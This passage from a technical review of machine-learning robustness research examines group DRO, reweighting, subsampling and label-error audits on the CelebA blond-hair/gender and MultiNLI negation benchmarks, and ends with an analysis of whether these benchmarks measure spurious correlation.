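Seo and colleagues ran a partly similar test on CelebA. They trained group DRO with gender as the only attribute, then measured mean accuracy over groups that combined gender with each of 25 other traits. For blond hair, accuracy averaged 90.8%, close to the 91.4% for gender alone and well above the 79.1% for standard training. Correcting for gender didn't create a serious new weakness. However, every test group included gender, so good results on gender raised these figures. The test doesn't show how a model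 would do on an entirely different attribute.

### Searching for the attribute automatically

Several methods try to correct a model without anyone naming the attribute. Nam and colleagues use the observation that networks learn examples that follow a harmful correlation first. They train one network to concentrate on easy examples, which should make it rely on the attribute, and use its failures to train a second network. Each example $x$ with label $y$ gets the weight

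$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}}(x,y)}{\ell_{\text{first}}(x,y) + \ell_{\text{second}}(x,y)},$$

where the two terms are the losses of the two networks. If the first network has a loss of 3.0 on a blond man and the second has 0.5, his weight is 0.86. An example with losses of 0.1 and 0.5 gets only 0.17.

Nam and colleagues report that, for the two hair-colour groups that go against the correlation, this raised accuracy from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to the 83.4% of group DRO. When Seo and colleagues reran the method, its worst-group accuracy for blond hair was 34.2%, below the 41.0% of standard training. They attribute the low accuracy to training only the final layer of the network. A variant that started from their own trained network reached 58.0%.

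Seo and colleagues look for the attribute in the network's internal features. They train a network to recognize blond hair, then group the pictures within each label into clusters with similar features. They then train a new network, giving more weight to clusters that are small or have a high loss. This raised worst-group accuracy from 41.0% to 82.5%, compared with 87.9% for group DRO. Although the first network never received gender labels, pictures of non-blond men had features similar to one another, as did pictures of blond women. The clusters therefore probably match part of the division by gender, but the accuracies don't show how closely.

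A method can also improve worst-group accuracy without isolating the minority group. *Just Train Twice* gives extra weight to training examples that a first network gets wrong. On CelebA, blond women outnumbered blond men among these examples by more than eight to one, so the method selected for the rare label, blond, more than for gender. Its final worst-group accuracy was still 81.1%. However, it used gender information when choosing its settings, through the group labels on the validation images.

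*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) reverses the roles of label and attribute by training a classifier to recognize gender. It also trains a second network to discover what the classifier relies on. The second network identified the amount of visible hair, which is not one of CelebA's forty labeled traits.

Delzer and Bender are less optimistic about automatic group labels. They used SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. It had difficulty with complex features and with very small minority groups, which are the most important groups for a correction method to find.

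In MultiNLI, Gururangan and colleagues' word ranking recovered negation, but it also produced many other words, and people had to decide which to treat as spurious. A search based on a model's errors would probably have more trouble finding negation, because few of the errors a model makes under standard training are in the two minority groups.

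## What balancing the data reveals about the cause

Standard training could do badly on blond men for several reasons. Blond hair is correlated with being a woman in the training data, blond people of either gender are rare, and there are only 1,387 blond men. Researchers can partly separate these causes by rebalancing the training data. Balancing the classes makes each label equally common but leaves the correlation in place, whereas balancing the groups removes both the label imbalance and the correlation.

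### What each kind of balancing changes

Subsampling cuts each group to the size of the smallest. This leaves 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training pictures (3.4%) and 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 of MultiNLI's 206,175 pairs (4.4%). In CelebA, it keeps every picture of a blond man but only one in 52 pictures of non-blond women. Reweighting keeps all the examples and draws equally often from each group. In an epoch of 162,770 draws, each picture of a blond man appears about 29 times on average, and each picture of a non-blond woman 0.57 times.

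Subsampling only the classes leaves 48,534 CelebA pictures. The next table applies the earlier odds calculation to the three versions of the training set. The last two columns show how strong the evidence from the hair should be before a model that uses gender answers "blond".

| Training set | Pictures | Women who are blond | Men who are blond | Evidence needed, woman | Evidence needed, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
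| Original | 162,770 | 24.2% | 2.0% | 3.1 | 48 |
| Equal classes | 48,534 | 64.6% | 10.6% | 0.55 | 8.4 |
| Equal groups | 5,548 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

When the classes are balanced, gender becomes more useful for predicting hair colour, because most of the women are then blond. Labelling every woman blond and every man not blond is correct for 71.3% of the pictures, compared with 50% for giving every picture the same label.

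On this calculation, class balancing reduces the evidence needed to predict blond hair by the same factor of 5.7 for both genders. It should therefore still raise accuracy on blond men, but lower it on non-blond women. It should not reduce the influence of gender, because the model needs about 15 times as much evidence for a man as for a woman both before and after balancing. Only group balancing makes the thresholds for men and women equal.

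MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, with between 68,622 and 68,897 pairs each, so a rare label can't explain the accuracy gap between its groups. Balancing the groups raises the share of pairs with a negation word from 7.1% to 50%, and lowers the share of contradictions among those pairs from 76.1% to a third.

### The measured effect of balancing

Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling and reweighting, by class and by group, with standard training and group DRO. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, weight penalty and batch size (the number of examples per adjustment), and ran each combination five times. They kept the settings and the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Sagawa and colleagues had already compared group reweighting with standard training and group DRO in a smaller search. The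 table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set for both experiments.

| Method | CelebA, Sagawa | CelebA, Idrissi | MultiNLI, Sagawa | MultiNLI, Idrissi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.8% | 79.7% | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Classes subsampled | – | 79.9% | – | 64.9% |
| Classes reweighted | – | 82.9% | – | 68.0% |
| Groups subsampled | – | 85.6% | – | 68.9% |
| Groups reweighted | 83.3% | 84.3% | 64.8% | 69.6% |
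| Group DRO | 88.9% | 86.9% | 77.7% | 78.0% |

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, reweighting the groups raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 35.5 points over standard training, compared with 41.1 points for group DRO. Both methods had an average accuracy of 92.9%. On MultiNLI, reweighting did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 1.6 points lower than with standard training, a difference smaller than its standard error. Average accuracy was also 1.6 points lower.

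In Idrissi and colleagues' CelebA results, group methods rank ahead of class methods and standard training comes last, as one would expect. But the best and worst methods differ by only 7.2 points, or about 13 pictures if blond men were always the worst group. The researchers found no statistically significant difference among the methods that ignore gender in training, or among the three that use it.

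On MultiNLI, three nearly identical procedures scored up to 3.1 points apart because of chance and the settings chosen for each. Subsampling the classes removes only 309 of the 206,175 pairs, so it is practically the same as standard training, but it scored 2.7 points lower. Reweighting the classes also changes almost nothing, and it scored 0.4 points higher. Balancing the groups improved on standard training by only 1.3 or 2.0 points, so it may have had no effect. Group DRO improved on it by 10.4 points, which is too much to dismiss in this way.

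Idrissi and colleagues advise against subsampling classes, suggesting that it may discard most of the worst group. That can't be the reason on MultiNLI, where it discards almost nothing, or on CelebA, where it keeps every blond man. It is a better explanation for Waterbirds. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that subsampling classes does harm when the larger class contains a small minority group. Waterbirds has only 184 landbirds on water, and cutting the landbird class to the size of the waterbird class leaves about 56 of them.

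How much of CelebA's gap comes from the rare label depends on the experiment. Seo and colleagues found that class weighting achieved about a quarter of group DRO's improvement. Idrissi and colleagues found gains of 0.2 and 3.2 points from class balancing, but their standard model started at 79.7%, which left much less room to improve. Both results fit the calculation above, in which class balancing helps blond men but leaves gender with as much influence as before.

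### Why standard training reached 79.7% on CelebA

The largest disagreement in the table is over standard training on CelebA, where Idrissi and colleagues' figure is 32 points higher than the other team's. If the worst group was blond men, their model classified about 57 more of the 180 correctly. Both teams trained a ResNet-50 on the same pictures with the same objective and used group labels to choose the settings and the stopping time.

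One difference is the size of the hyperparameter search. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 pictures and tried three weight penalties, each with the highest learning rate at which training was stable. In their main experiment, that rate was 0.00001 for a penalty of 0.1. Idrissi and colleagues' five best settings for standard training used the same penalty and batch size but learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.001, and training stopped after 37 epochs on average.

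This suggests an explanation that neither team tested. At a high learning rate, accuracy in a small group may vary a lot from one epoch to the next. Choosing the best of 60 epochs by worst-group accuracy would then select an epoch when the network predicted "blond" unusually often. Idrissi and colleagues' tables give only worst-group accuracy, so they don't show how much accuracy fell in the other groups.

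In another experiment, they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, and worst-group accuracy under standard training fell by 15.6 points, averaged over CelebA, MultiNLI and two other datasets. That drop is more than twice group DRO's 7.0-point advantage over standard training on the same average. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

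The reference gap of 47 points on CelebA depends on the data, the objective and how widely researchers search for good settings. In the original comparison, 41 points separated standard training from group DRO. A wide search gained 32 of them and needed group labels only for the validation pictures.

### Fixed weights compared with group DRO

On MultiNLI, the two teams agree that group DRO does far better than balancing the groups. Both methods use the same labels, but they combine the group losses differently. Reweighting minimizes their plain mean,

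$$\hat\theta_{\text{rw}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

while group DRO minimizes the largest. With reweighting, a low loss on an easy group can therefore make up for a high loss on a hard one.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that well-chosen fixed weights can match group DRO if the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Neural network losses are not convex, so suitable weights may not exist for them.

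A simplified version of their counterexample shows why. Suppose a network can reach only three states. In the first, its loss is 0.6 on each of two groups. In the second, the losses are 0 and 1.0, and in the third they are 1.0 and 0. For any group weights that add up to one, the better of the last two states has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so reweighting never leads to the first state. Group DRO does, because the first state's worst-group loss is 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the other two. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

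Weighting the groups equally looks like a poor choice for MultiNLI in particular, because it gives half of the total weight to pairs with a negation word. A sixth of the total goes to contradictions with a negation word, which models already classify with 94.5% accuracy after standard training. Contradictions without one, the group with the second-lowest accuracy, fall from 27.9% of the weight to 16.7%. Group DRO avoids this problem because its weights change during training.

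Sagawa and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that reweighting overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Neither team's tables give every group's accuracy under reweighting, so accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation word may have stayed low, or it may have risen while another group became the worst.

Idrissi and colleagues put the failure down to the cost of balancing. Negation words help with only a small part of MultiNLI, so a model gains little when balancing removes the correlation, and it loses training data. They argue that reweighting has a similar cost if training stops early, because the model has by then seen only some of the examples in the large groups. After $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples is

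$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right).$$

Their best reweighted model for MultiNLI stopped after two epochs. By the formula, it had trained on about 64% of the largest group, whereas subsampling keeps 2.3%. Losing data is therefore a good explanation for subsampling's weak result, but a less convincing one for reweighting's.

They make the same argument for CelebA, saying that the best reweighted model stopped after 3 epochs and had seen only 44% of the majority examples. But the formula gives 44% for one epoch, and their table of settings lists an average of 6.2 epochs. After 6.2 epochs, the model would have seen about 97% of the majority examples.

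### What happens to reweighting in long training

Reweighting also depends heavily on when training stops. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent image network than ResNet-50, on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual. They balanced the classes either by drawing blond pictures more often or by giving those pictures more weight in the loss. With both methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. Subsampling the classes avoided the collapse, and worst-group accuracy reached 74.1%. They found the same pattern with ResNet and Swin Transformer, another image network.

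An earlier paper from the same group had encountered the problem without explaining it. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported 67.2% for class-balanced training on CelebA without early stopping, and quoted 76.8% from other work that used early stopping. On MultiNLI, which has no class imbalance to correct, the result with early stopping was 1.2 points lower than the result without it.

The explanation proposed in 2024 is that the network overfits to blond men, the minority group within the rare class. When blond and non-blond pictures are equally likely to be sampled, each blond picture appears about 3.4 times per epoch, or 67 times in the experiment's 20 epochs, which gives the network many chances to memorize individual blond men. Each picture of a blond woman appears just as often, but blond women follow the correlation, so the network can classify them with less memorization.

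Idrissi and colleagues explain that, as with group DRO at convergence, example weights have little effect once the training loss is close to zero. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, training it with the standard loss and no weight penalty leads to the same final boundary for any positive example weights. Subsampling can change the boundary because it removes some of the examples that determine it. The linear result would explain why reweighted networks end up similar to unweighted ones, although the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

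The two accounts are compatible, and Idrissi and colleagues' results fit both. When they allowed neither early stopping nor a strong weight penalty, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and only 1.5 for group subsampling.

A second paper led by Sagawa, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), reports that larger networks were less accurate on the worst group with reweighting but more accurate with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network trained on the 3.4% of pictures left after subsampling got 84.9% of the worst group right. A small network with reweighting got 74.4%, although their average accuracy was almost the same (88.9% and 88.7%).

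*Why Does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation for the surprising benefit of discarding 97% of the data, based on the most extreme examples in each group. A classifier that separates its training data perfectly may place its boundary midway between the extremes of two groups, and a larger group tends to have more distant extremes. Suppose the tails of both groups are exponential, with a typical length of 1. The most extreme of 66,874 non-blond men would then lie, on average, about 3.9 units further out than the most extreme of 1,387 blond men. This would move the boundary about 1.9 units towards the blond men and put more of them on the wrong side. Cutting the groups to equal size removes this shift. The theory is for linear classifiers and applies best when there are few features, but the paper also reports a benefit from subsampling on real data using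 only the top few features of a trained network.

As a compromise, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues suggest discarding part of the larger class and then drawing equally from the two classes. If twice as many non-blond as blond pictures remain, each blond picture is drawn twice as often as each non-blond one, instead of 5.7 times as often. On CelebA this greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat plain subsampling. They didn't need gender labels to choose among the balancing methods, because choosing by the worse class's validation accuracy gave the same result as choosing by worst-group accuracy. That qualifies Idrissi and colleagues' conclusion about the importance of group labels, though the choice was among a few balancing methods with other settings fixed.

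Balancing groups instead of classes doesn't always prevent the collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found a collapse on CelebA both when they sampled rare groups more often and when they gave more weight to the loss on those groups. On MultiNLI, only weighting the loss caused a collapse. They suggest that this method overweights noisy signals from the minority groups.

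The two forms of reweighting have the same effect on average, so the difference on MultiNLI probably comes from how much individual training steps vary. With ordinary sampling, only about one in five batches of 32 pairs contains an entailment with a negation word. If the weights are inversely proportional to group size, that pair counts 44 times as much as an entailment without a negation word and can dominate the step. Drawing such pairs more often spreads the same total weight over many steps.

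### Small groups without a correlation

Group balancing removes both the correlation and the shortage of minority examples, so it can't show which caused the gap. Another experiment by Hill and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data fixed, and varied the size of the minority group in each class from 5% to 100% of the majority group. They tested both standard training and last-layer retraining, which refits only a trained network's final layer on held-out examples.

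They list men as the minority group in both CelebA classes, and sentence pairs with a negation word as the minority group in all three MultiNLI classes. If they used the same ratio in every class, as their description suggests, then gender was unrelated to hair colour at every ratio, and only the number of men changed.

Last-layer retraining tended to improve worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On CelebA, a shortage of men therefore seems to do some harm even without a correlation or a rare label. Part of the original gap on blond men may have the same cause, in which case the gap overstates how much the network relies on gender.

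On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the share of pairs with a negation word approached half of the data. Hill and colleagues cite a later finding that the best mixture for this dataset has more examples from majority groups than from minority groups. This is consistent with the poor results of equal weights and suggests that a shortage of examples with negation words is not the main reason for MultiNLI's gap.

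## Whether the labels in the small groups can be trusted

If 10% of the 180 test pictures labelled as blond men had the wrong hair label, a perfect classifier would score 90% on that group. The same number of wrong labels, 18, among the 7,535 pictures of non-blond men would lower its score on that group by only 0.2 percentage points.

A small group also contains mislabelled examples from larger groups. Suppose the labellers marked 1% of the non-blond men in CelebA's training set as blond. That would add about 670 pictures to the blond-men group, which has only 1,387. Marking 1% of the blond men as non-blond would remove about 14.

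Wrong hair labels and wrong gender labels push the measured accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose a share $p$ of the pictures labelled as blond men really show non-blond men, and a share $q$ show blond women. If $a$ stands for the model's real accuracy on each kind of picture, the measured accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{measured}} = (1-p-q)\,a_{\text{blond men}} + p\,(1-a_{\text{non-blond men}}) + q\,a_{\text{blond women}}.$$

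A non-blond man labelled blond counts as a mistake whenever the model classifies him correctly, while a blond woman labelled male is easy for a model that uses gender. The ResNet-50 in *Just Train Twice* scored 47.2% on blond men, 89.1% on blond women and 99.3% on non-blond men. At these rates, its accuracy on actual blond men would be about 59% if a fifth of the blond-men group were really non-blond men, or about 37% if that fifth were blond women.

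Group DRO's results limit how many hair labels in the blond-men group can be plainly wrong. Sagawa and colleagues' best model scored 88.9% on its worst group, so it recognized at least 88.9% of non-blond men as not blond. It would therefore have been marked wrong on most ordinary non-blond men mislabelled as blond, and it could not have reached 88.9% on the blond-men group if more than about 12.5% of the group, or 22 pictures, were mislabelled this way. This limit doesn't cover borderline cases such as light brown hair, or blond women labelled as men.

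### What the audits of CelebA found

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, checked the labels in three ways. First, two annotators independently judged all forty attributes in 1,000 random pictures, seeing only the cropped faces. Second, the team found 5,068 duplicate pairs, each containing two different edits of the same photograph, and compared the official labels within each pair. Third, two people judged at least 500 pictures for each value of an attribute, settled their disagreements, and compared the results with the official labels.

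| Trait | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000 pictures) | Official labels differed (of 5,068 pairs) | Wrong among "yes" labels | Wrong among "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond Hair | 101 | 112 | – | – |
| Brown Hair | 284 | 376 | – | – |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | – | – |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.41% |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.43% |

The third check covered only the twelve traits on which the annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. Agreement on blond hair, the label in the standard test, was 89.9%, so the audit gives no error rate for it.

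The duplicates still show that some hair labels are wrong, because two copies of one photograph can't be both blond and not blond. The pairs contain 1,606 pictures labelled blond, and 112 of them, or 7%, have a duplicate labelled not blond. This count misses pairs in which both labels are wrong. The blond label differs within 2.2% of pairs, whereas the annotators disagreed about it on 10.1% of pictures. They had no written definition of blond hair, and cropping may have cut off some of the hair.

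Wu and colleagues don't say how many of the 112 contradictory pairs show men. If blond hair is as rare among the men in the duplicates as in the training set, only about 90 of the pictures are labeled both blond and male. Ten contradictory pairs of men would then affect 11% of those 90 pictures. If men made up the same share of the contradictory pairs as of the pictures, there would be about 50 contradictory pairs of men, and they would affect more than half of the 90.

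The gender label is much more consistent, but almost all of its errors are women labelled male. If 4.2% of the test pictures labelled male showed women, and those women were blond as often as other women in the test set, about 65 of the 180 "blond men" would be blond women. That estimate is probably too high, because labellers may have been less likely to mistake a woman for a man if she had long blond hair. It is also uncertain, since the 4.2% comes from only 21 pictures. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) also says that CelebA's gender and age labels are often incorrect. It reports that the same image often appears several times with slightly different crops, which would leave fewer than 180 independent pictures in the group.

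*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the pictures have one or more wrong labels. Each picture has forty labels, so an average error rate of 1% would produce that figure if the errors were independent. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the hair colour labels are. The same paper argues that classifiers perform poorly on many CelebA traits because the labels are poor, and it questions whether the dataset is suitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification.

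None of these audits counts the label errors among blond men, and no published count seems to exist. A few people with a written definition of "blond" could check the 180 test pictures labeled as blond men in an afternoon. The training set would take longer, because mislabeled blond men may be anywhere among the 66,874 pictures labeled as non-blond men. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) extends a method called Confident Learning to rank pictures by how likely their labels are to be wrong. But Confident Learning relies on a trained model's predictions, so a model that uses gender to predict hair color would also flag blond men whose labels are correct.

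High accuracy on the official test set doesn't show that the labels are right either. Wu and colleagues corrected the labels for "mouth slightly open", where about 21% of the "no" labels were wrong. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on the original labels scored 94.0%. A network trained on the original labels scored only 85.2% when tested on the corrected ones, while one trained and tested on corrected labels scored 95.3%. The network trained on the original labels had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes. If the labellers judged men and women by different standards, a model would need to use gender to reproduce the hair labels, as with the label Young.

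Wrong test labels can also change which model looks better. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports that ResNet-18 beats the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet with corrected labels if the prevalence of originally mislabelled examples increases by 6%. On CelebA, a two-point difference in worst-group accuracy amounts to about four pictures of blond men, so a few doubtful labels could reverse the ranking of two good methods.

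### Training with wrong labels

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped labels in CelebA's training set and measured worst-group accuracy. They compared group DRO with three other methods. AFR retrains a network's final layer with more weight on examples the original network did badly on. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with similar ones. POTER is the team's own method.

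| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random is a harsh test because it can make most of the labels in a small group wrong. About 6,690 non-blond men become "blond", while about 1,250 real blond men keep their label, so 84% of the men labelled blond are not blond. CelebA's official labels can hardly be that inaccurate, given how well group DRO does with them.

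In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues flipped only the labels of blond men. At the highest rate, 60%, about 830 labels were wrong, or 0.5% of the training set. KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 63.7%, lower than when 30% of all labels were wrong, probably because most of the pictures similar to a mislabelled blond man were also labelled "not blond", so the comparison confirmed the error. POTER still reached 84.8%. This kind of noise removes blond men from their group without adding anyone else, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the group contains many non-blond men.

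Methods that give more weight to hard examples have no obvious way to tell a rare example from a mislabelled one, since both have a high loss. Suppose a model gives every true label a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05. On a wrong label its loss is 3.0. If 10% of the blond men's labels are wrong, the group's mean loss is

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 3.0 \approx 0.35,$$

about seven times that of a group with correct labels. Group DRO would keep adding weight to blond men although the model does equally well on everyone. The weights that Nam and colleagues compute from two networks have a similar problem. An example with a loss of 3.0 in both networks gets a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.17 for the easy example described earlier.

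Jo and colleagues argue that loss-based methods do badly with noisy labels because they give extra weight to mislabelled pictures. Their evidence is the drop in accuracy, and they don't report how often this happened. They also give no results for standard training on noisy labels, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the weighting and how much from the noise itself.

POTER gives more weight to training pictures that resemble validation pictures with the same label, mainly those from the minority groups, and doesn't use the loss. It compares pictures using features from a network trained on other data. With the official labels, blond men received an average weight of 12.68 and non-blond men 0.35. A non-blond man labelled blond should get little weight because he doesn't look like the blond men in the validation set. But this depends on the validation labels being correct, and the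 labels of the 182 blond men in that set are unaudited, like those in the rest of CelebA.

### Disagreement in MultiNLI

For some MultiNLI pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and Williams and colleagues took the majority of those four labels and the one the writer intended. All five labels agreed on 58.2% of these pairs. The majority label differed from the writer's on 5.6%, and no label had a majority on 1.8%.

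Most pairs in Sagawa and colleagues' version have only the writer's label. If these labels are as reliable as the ones that were put to a vote, a vote would fail to confirm about 7% of them. Not all of those would be mistakes, because people can reasonably read some pairs in two ways.

Williams and colleagues don't give separate figures for hypotheses with a negation word, and nobody seems to have published them for the six groups. A worker asked for a sentence that might be true could easily write one with "never" that contradicts the premise. If 2% of negated contradictions were labeled "neutral" for this reason, they would make up about 130 of the 1,148 negated neutral pairs in the test set, the group on which standard training does worst. A model that correctly answered "contradiction" for all of them would appear to be misled by the negation word, and these pairs would account for about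 a third of the group's 370 errors.

Each worker's labels for the development pairs are public, so researchers could measure how often workers disagree in each group. The estimate for negated entailments would be rough, because the set contains about 150 of them, but it would still be useful.

### The objection to the gender label

A separate objection to CelebA is that outside annotators sorted everyone into two genders by appearance, which better hair labels would not change. Bell and colleagues conclude for this reason that researchers should not use CelebA for benchmarking. They argue that pairing hair colour with a binary gender label reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. CelebA passed their statistical tests, but they treat whether a benchmark is acceptable as a separate question from whether it is valid.

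The meaning of the label "Male" is also unclear. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* notes that it could refer to sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression, and assumes it means gender expression. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the dataset's labels, points out that the documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels or how they settled ambiguous cases. The audit therefore makes claims only about the labels, not about anyone's identity.

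The high consistency that Wu and colleagues measured doesn't show that the gender labels are correct, because annotators can agree about how a person looks and still be wrong about how that person identifies. For testing a network, though, appearance is arguably the right thing to label, because a network can only use what is visible in the picture. Calling the attribute "perceived gender" would make clear that it records appearance, but annotators would still have to assign one of the two values to people who fit neither.

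The main argument for keeping CelebA is that it is widely used, so a new method can be compared with years of earlier results. The correlation also arose in real photographs, without a researcher designing it. *Attention IoU* (2025), which studies bias through the image regions a network attends to, calls CelebA one of the most widely used benchmarks for debiasing and credits studies based on it with significant advances. It also acknowledges that the dataset has many flaws, including biases that the labels don't record, such as hair length.

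Published results are less comparable than they look, since worst-group accuracies for standard training range from about 41% to 80% depending on the setup. The datasets' long use also doesn't answer the objection of Bell and colleagues, which would apply even if every result were comparable. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* suggests that future work use self-identified gender, which would require data from people who have agreed to provide it.

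Researchers were still using CelebA in 2026. Jo and colleagues tested POTER on blond hair and gender, and *HSFM* and *SwordBench* also used the dataset.

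## A test of whether the two datasets measure spurious correlation

Researchers use CelebA and MultiNLI to decide which training methods correct best for spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues examined eleven such benchmarks to see whether scores on them measure that ability. CelebA passed their statistical tests, but they rejected it because of its gender label. MultiNLI did not pass, and they concluded that it is not a valid benchmark for this purpose.

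They started from SubpopBench, a comparison in which Yang and colleagues ran about twenty training methods on twelve datasets. The methods' rankings often differ from one dataset to another. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's final layer on held-out examples with groups of equal size, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second-lowest on NICO++, a set of photographs of common objects in different surroundings. A researcher with a new problem could not tell from these results whether to use DFR.

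### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlation. The first, ERM failure, is that standard training fails on some groups, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. They measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies. The second, discriminative power, is that different methods get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. The third, convergent validity, is that a benchmark ranks methods much as other benchmarks do when spurious correlation causes similar difficulty on them, and agrees less with benchmarks that differ in this respect.

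Bell and colleagues report a spread of 23.6 points on CelebA and 10.8 on MultiNLI for ERM failure. The group accuracies in *Just Train Twice* give similar values, 24.0 and 8.9.

A large spread in group accuracy doesn't show that the attribute caused it. To check their approach, Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animals and plants photographed in Asia or Europe, with the continent as the attribute and the same group sizes as Waterbirds. A simple classifier using a trained network's features could not tell the continents apart, so a model can hardly rely on the continent. The group accuracies still had a spread of 6.5 points, and the dataset satisfied the requirement. MultiNLI's spread likewise comes partly from neutral pairs being generally harder than entailments.

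### Mutual information and K

Convergent validity requires a measure of how much difficulty the spurious correlation causes. A common choice is the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the attribute $A$:

$$I(Y;A) = \sum_{y,a} P(y,a)\,\ln\frac{P(y,a)}{P(y)\,P(a)}.$$

This is the reduction in mean loss calculated earlier, when the attribute was added to a model that had used only the label frequencies. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.058 nats for CelebA and 0.030 nats for MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues report the same values, rounded to 0.06 and 0.03.

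Mutual information averages over all examples, so it understates how informative a rare attribute is when present. Knowing that a MultiNLI sentence pair contains a negation word reduces the expected loss on that pair by almost 0.4 nats, compared with 0.10 nats for knowing that a CelebA picture shows a man.

Bell and colleagues object to mutual information because it depends only on how often labels and attributes occur together. The difficulty for a model also depends on how easily it can recognize the attribute and learn the label. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, the mutual information between the bird and the recorded background would be unchanged, but no model could use the background. Mutual information also stays the same when the label and attribute swap roles, but Nam and colleagues found that swapping them could remove nearly all the harm from the correlation.

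Bell and colleagues therefore train two models on the same data. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ uses standard training, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ weights each example inversely to the size of its group, which penalizes use of the attribute. They compare how probable each model makes the correct labels in the worst test group (WG):

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

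They call $K$ a Bayes factor. That term usually refers to probabilities averaged over all possible settings of a model, but here each model is a single trained network, so $K$ is a log-likelihood ratio. If the $n$ test examples in the group are independent, the probability of all their labels is a product and its logarithm is a sum. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{WG}}\bigl[\ln p_{\text{RW}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \ln p_{\text{ERM}}(y_i \mid x_i)\bigr] = L_{\text{ERM}} - L_{\text{RW}},$$

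where $L$ is a model's mean loss on the group. The published formula doesn't include the division by $n$, but the reported values are so small that they are probably averages.

On this reading, CelebA's $K$ of 2.39 means that, for a typical worst-group picture, the reweighted model assigns the correct label about 11 times the probability that the standard model does. MultiNLI's $K$ of −0.15 means that the standard model assigns the correct label about 16% more probability than the reweighted model does.

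To check $K$, Bell and colleagues altered the images in Waterbirds. $K$ fell as they added noise to the backgrounds and rose as they added noise to the birds. Mutual information could not reflect either change. $K$ also rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. It stayed at 1.32 when they replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with urban and rural scenes.

On the original datasets, $K$ and mutual information give very different orders:

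| Dataset | Label and attribute | Network | Mutual information | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type, background | ResNet-50 | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| NICO++ | Object, surroundings | ResNet-50 | 0.11 | −0.47 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog, indoors or outdoors | ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| CelebA | Blond hair, gender | ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 2.39 |
| MultiNLI | Inference, negation word | BERT | 0.03 | −0.15 |
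| CivilComments | Abusive comment, group mentioned | BERT | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| CheXpert | Healthy chest X-ray, race and gender | ResNet-50 | under 0.001 | 1.35 |

CheXpert has almost no correlation between label and attribute, yet its $K$ is slightly higher than Waterbirds'. About 90% of its X-rays have the same label, and weighting the groups equally also corrects for this imbalance. $K$ therefore measures the harm from a rare label as well as from a spurious correlation.

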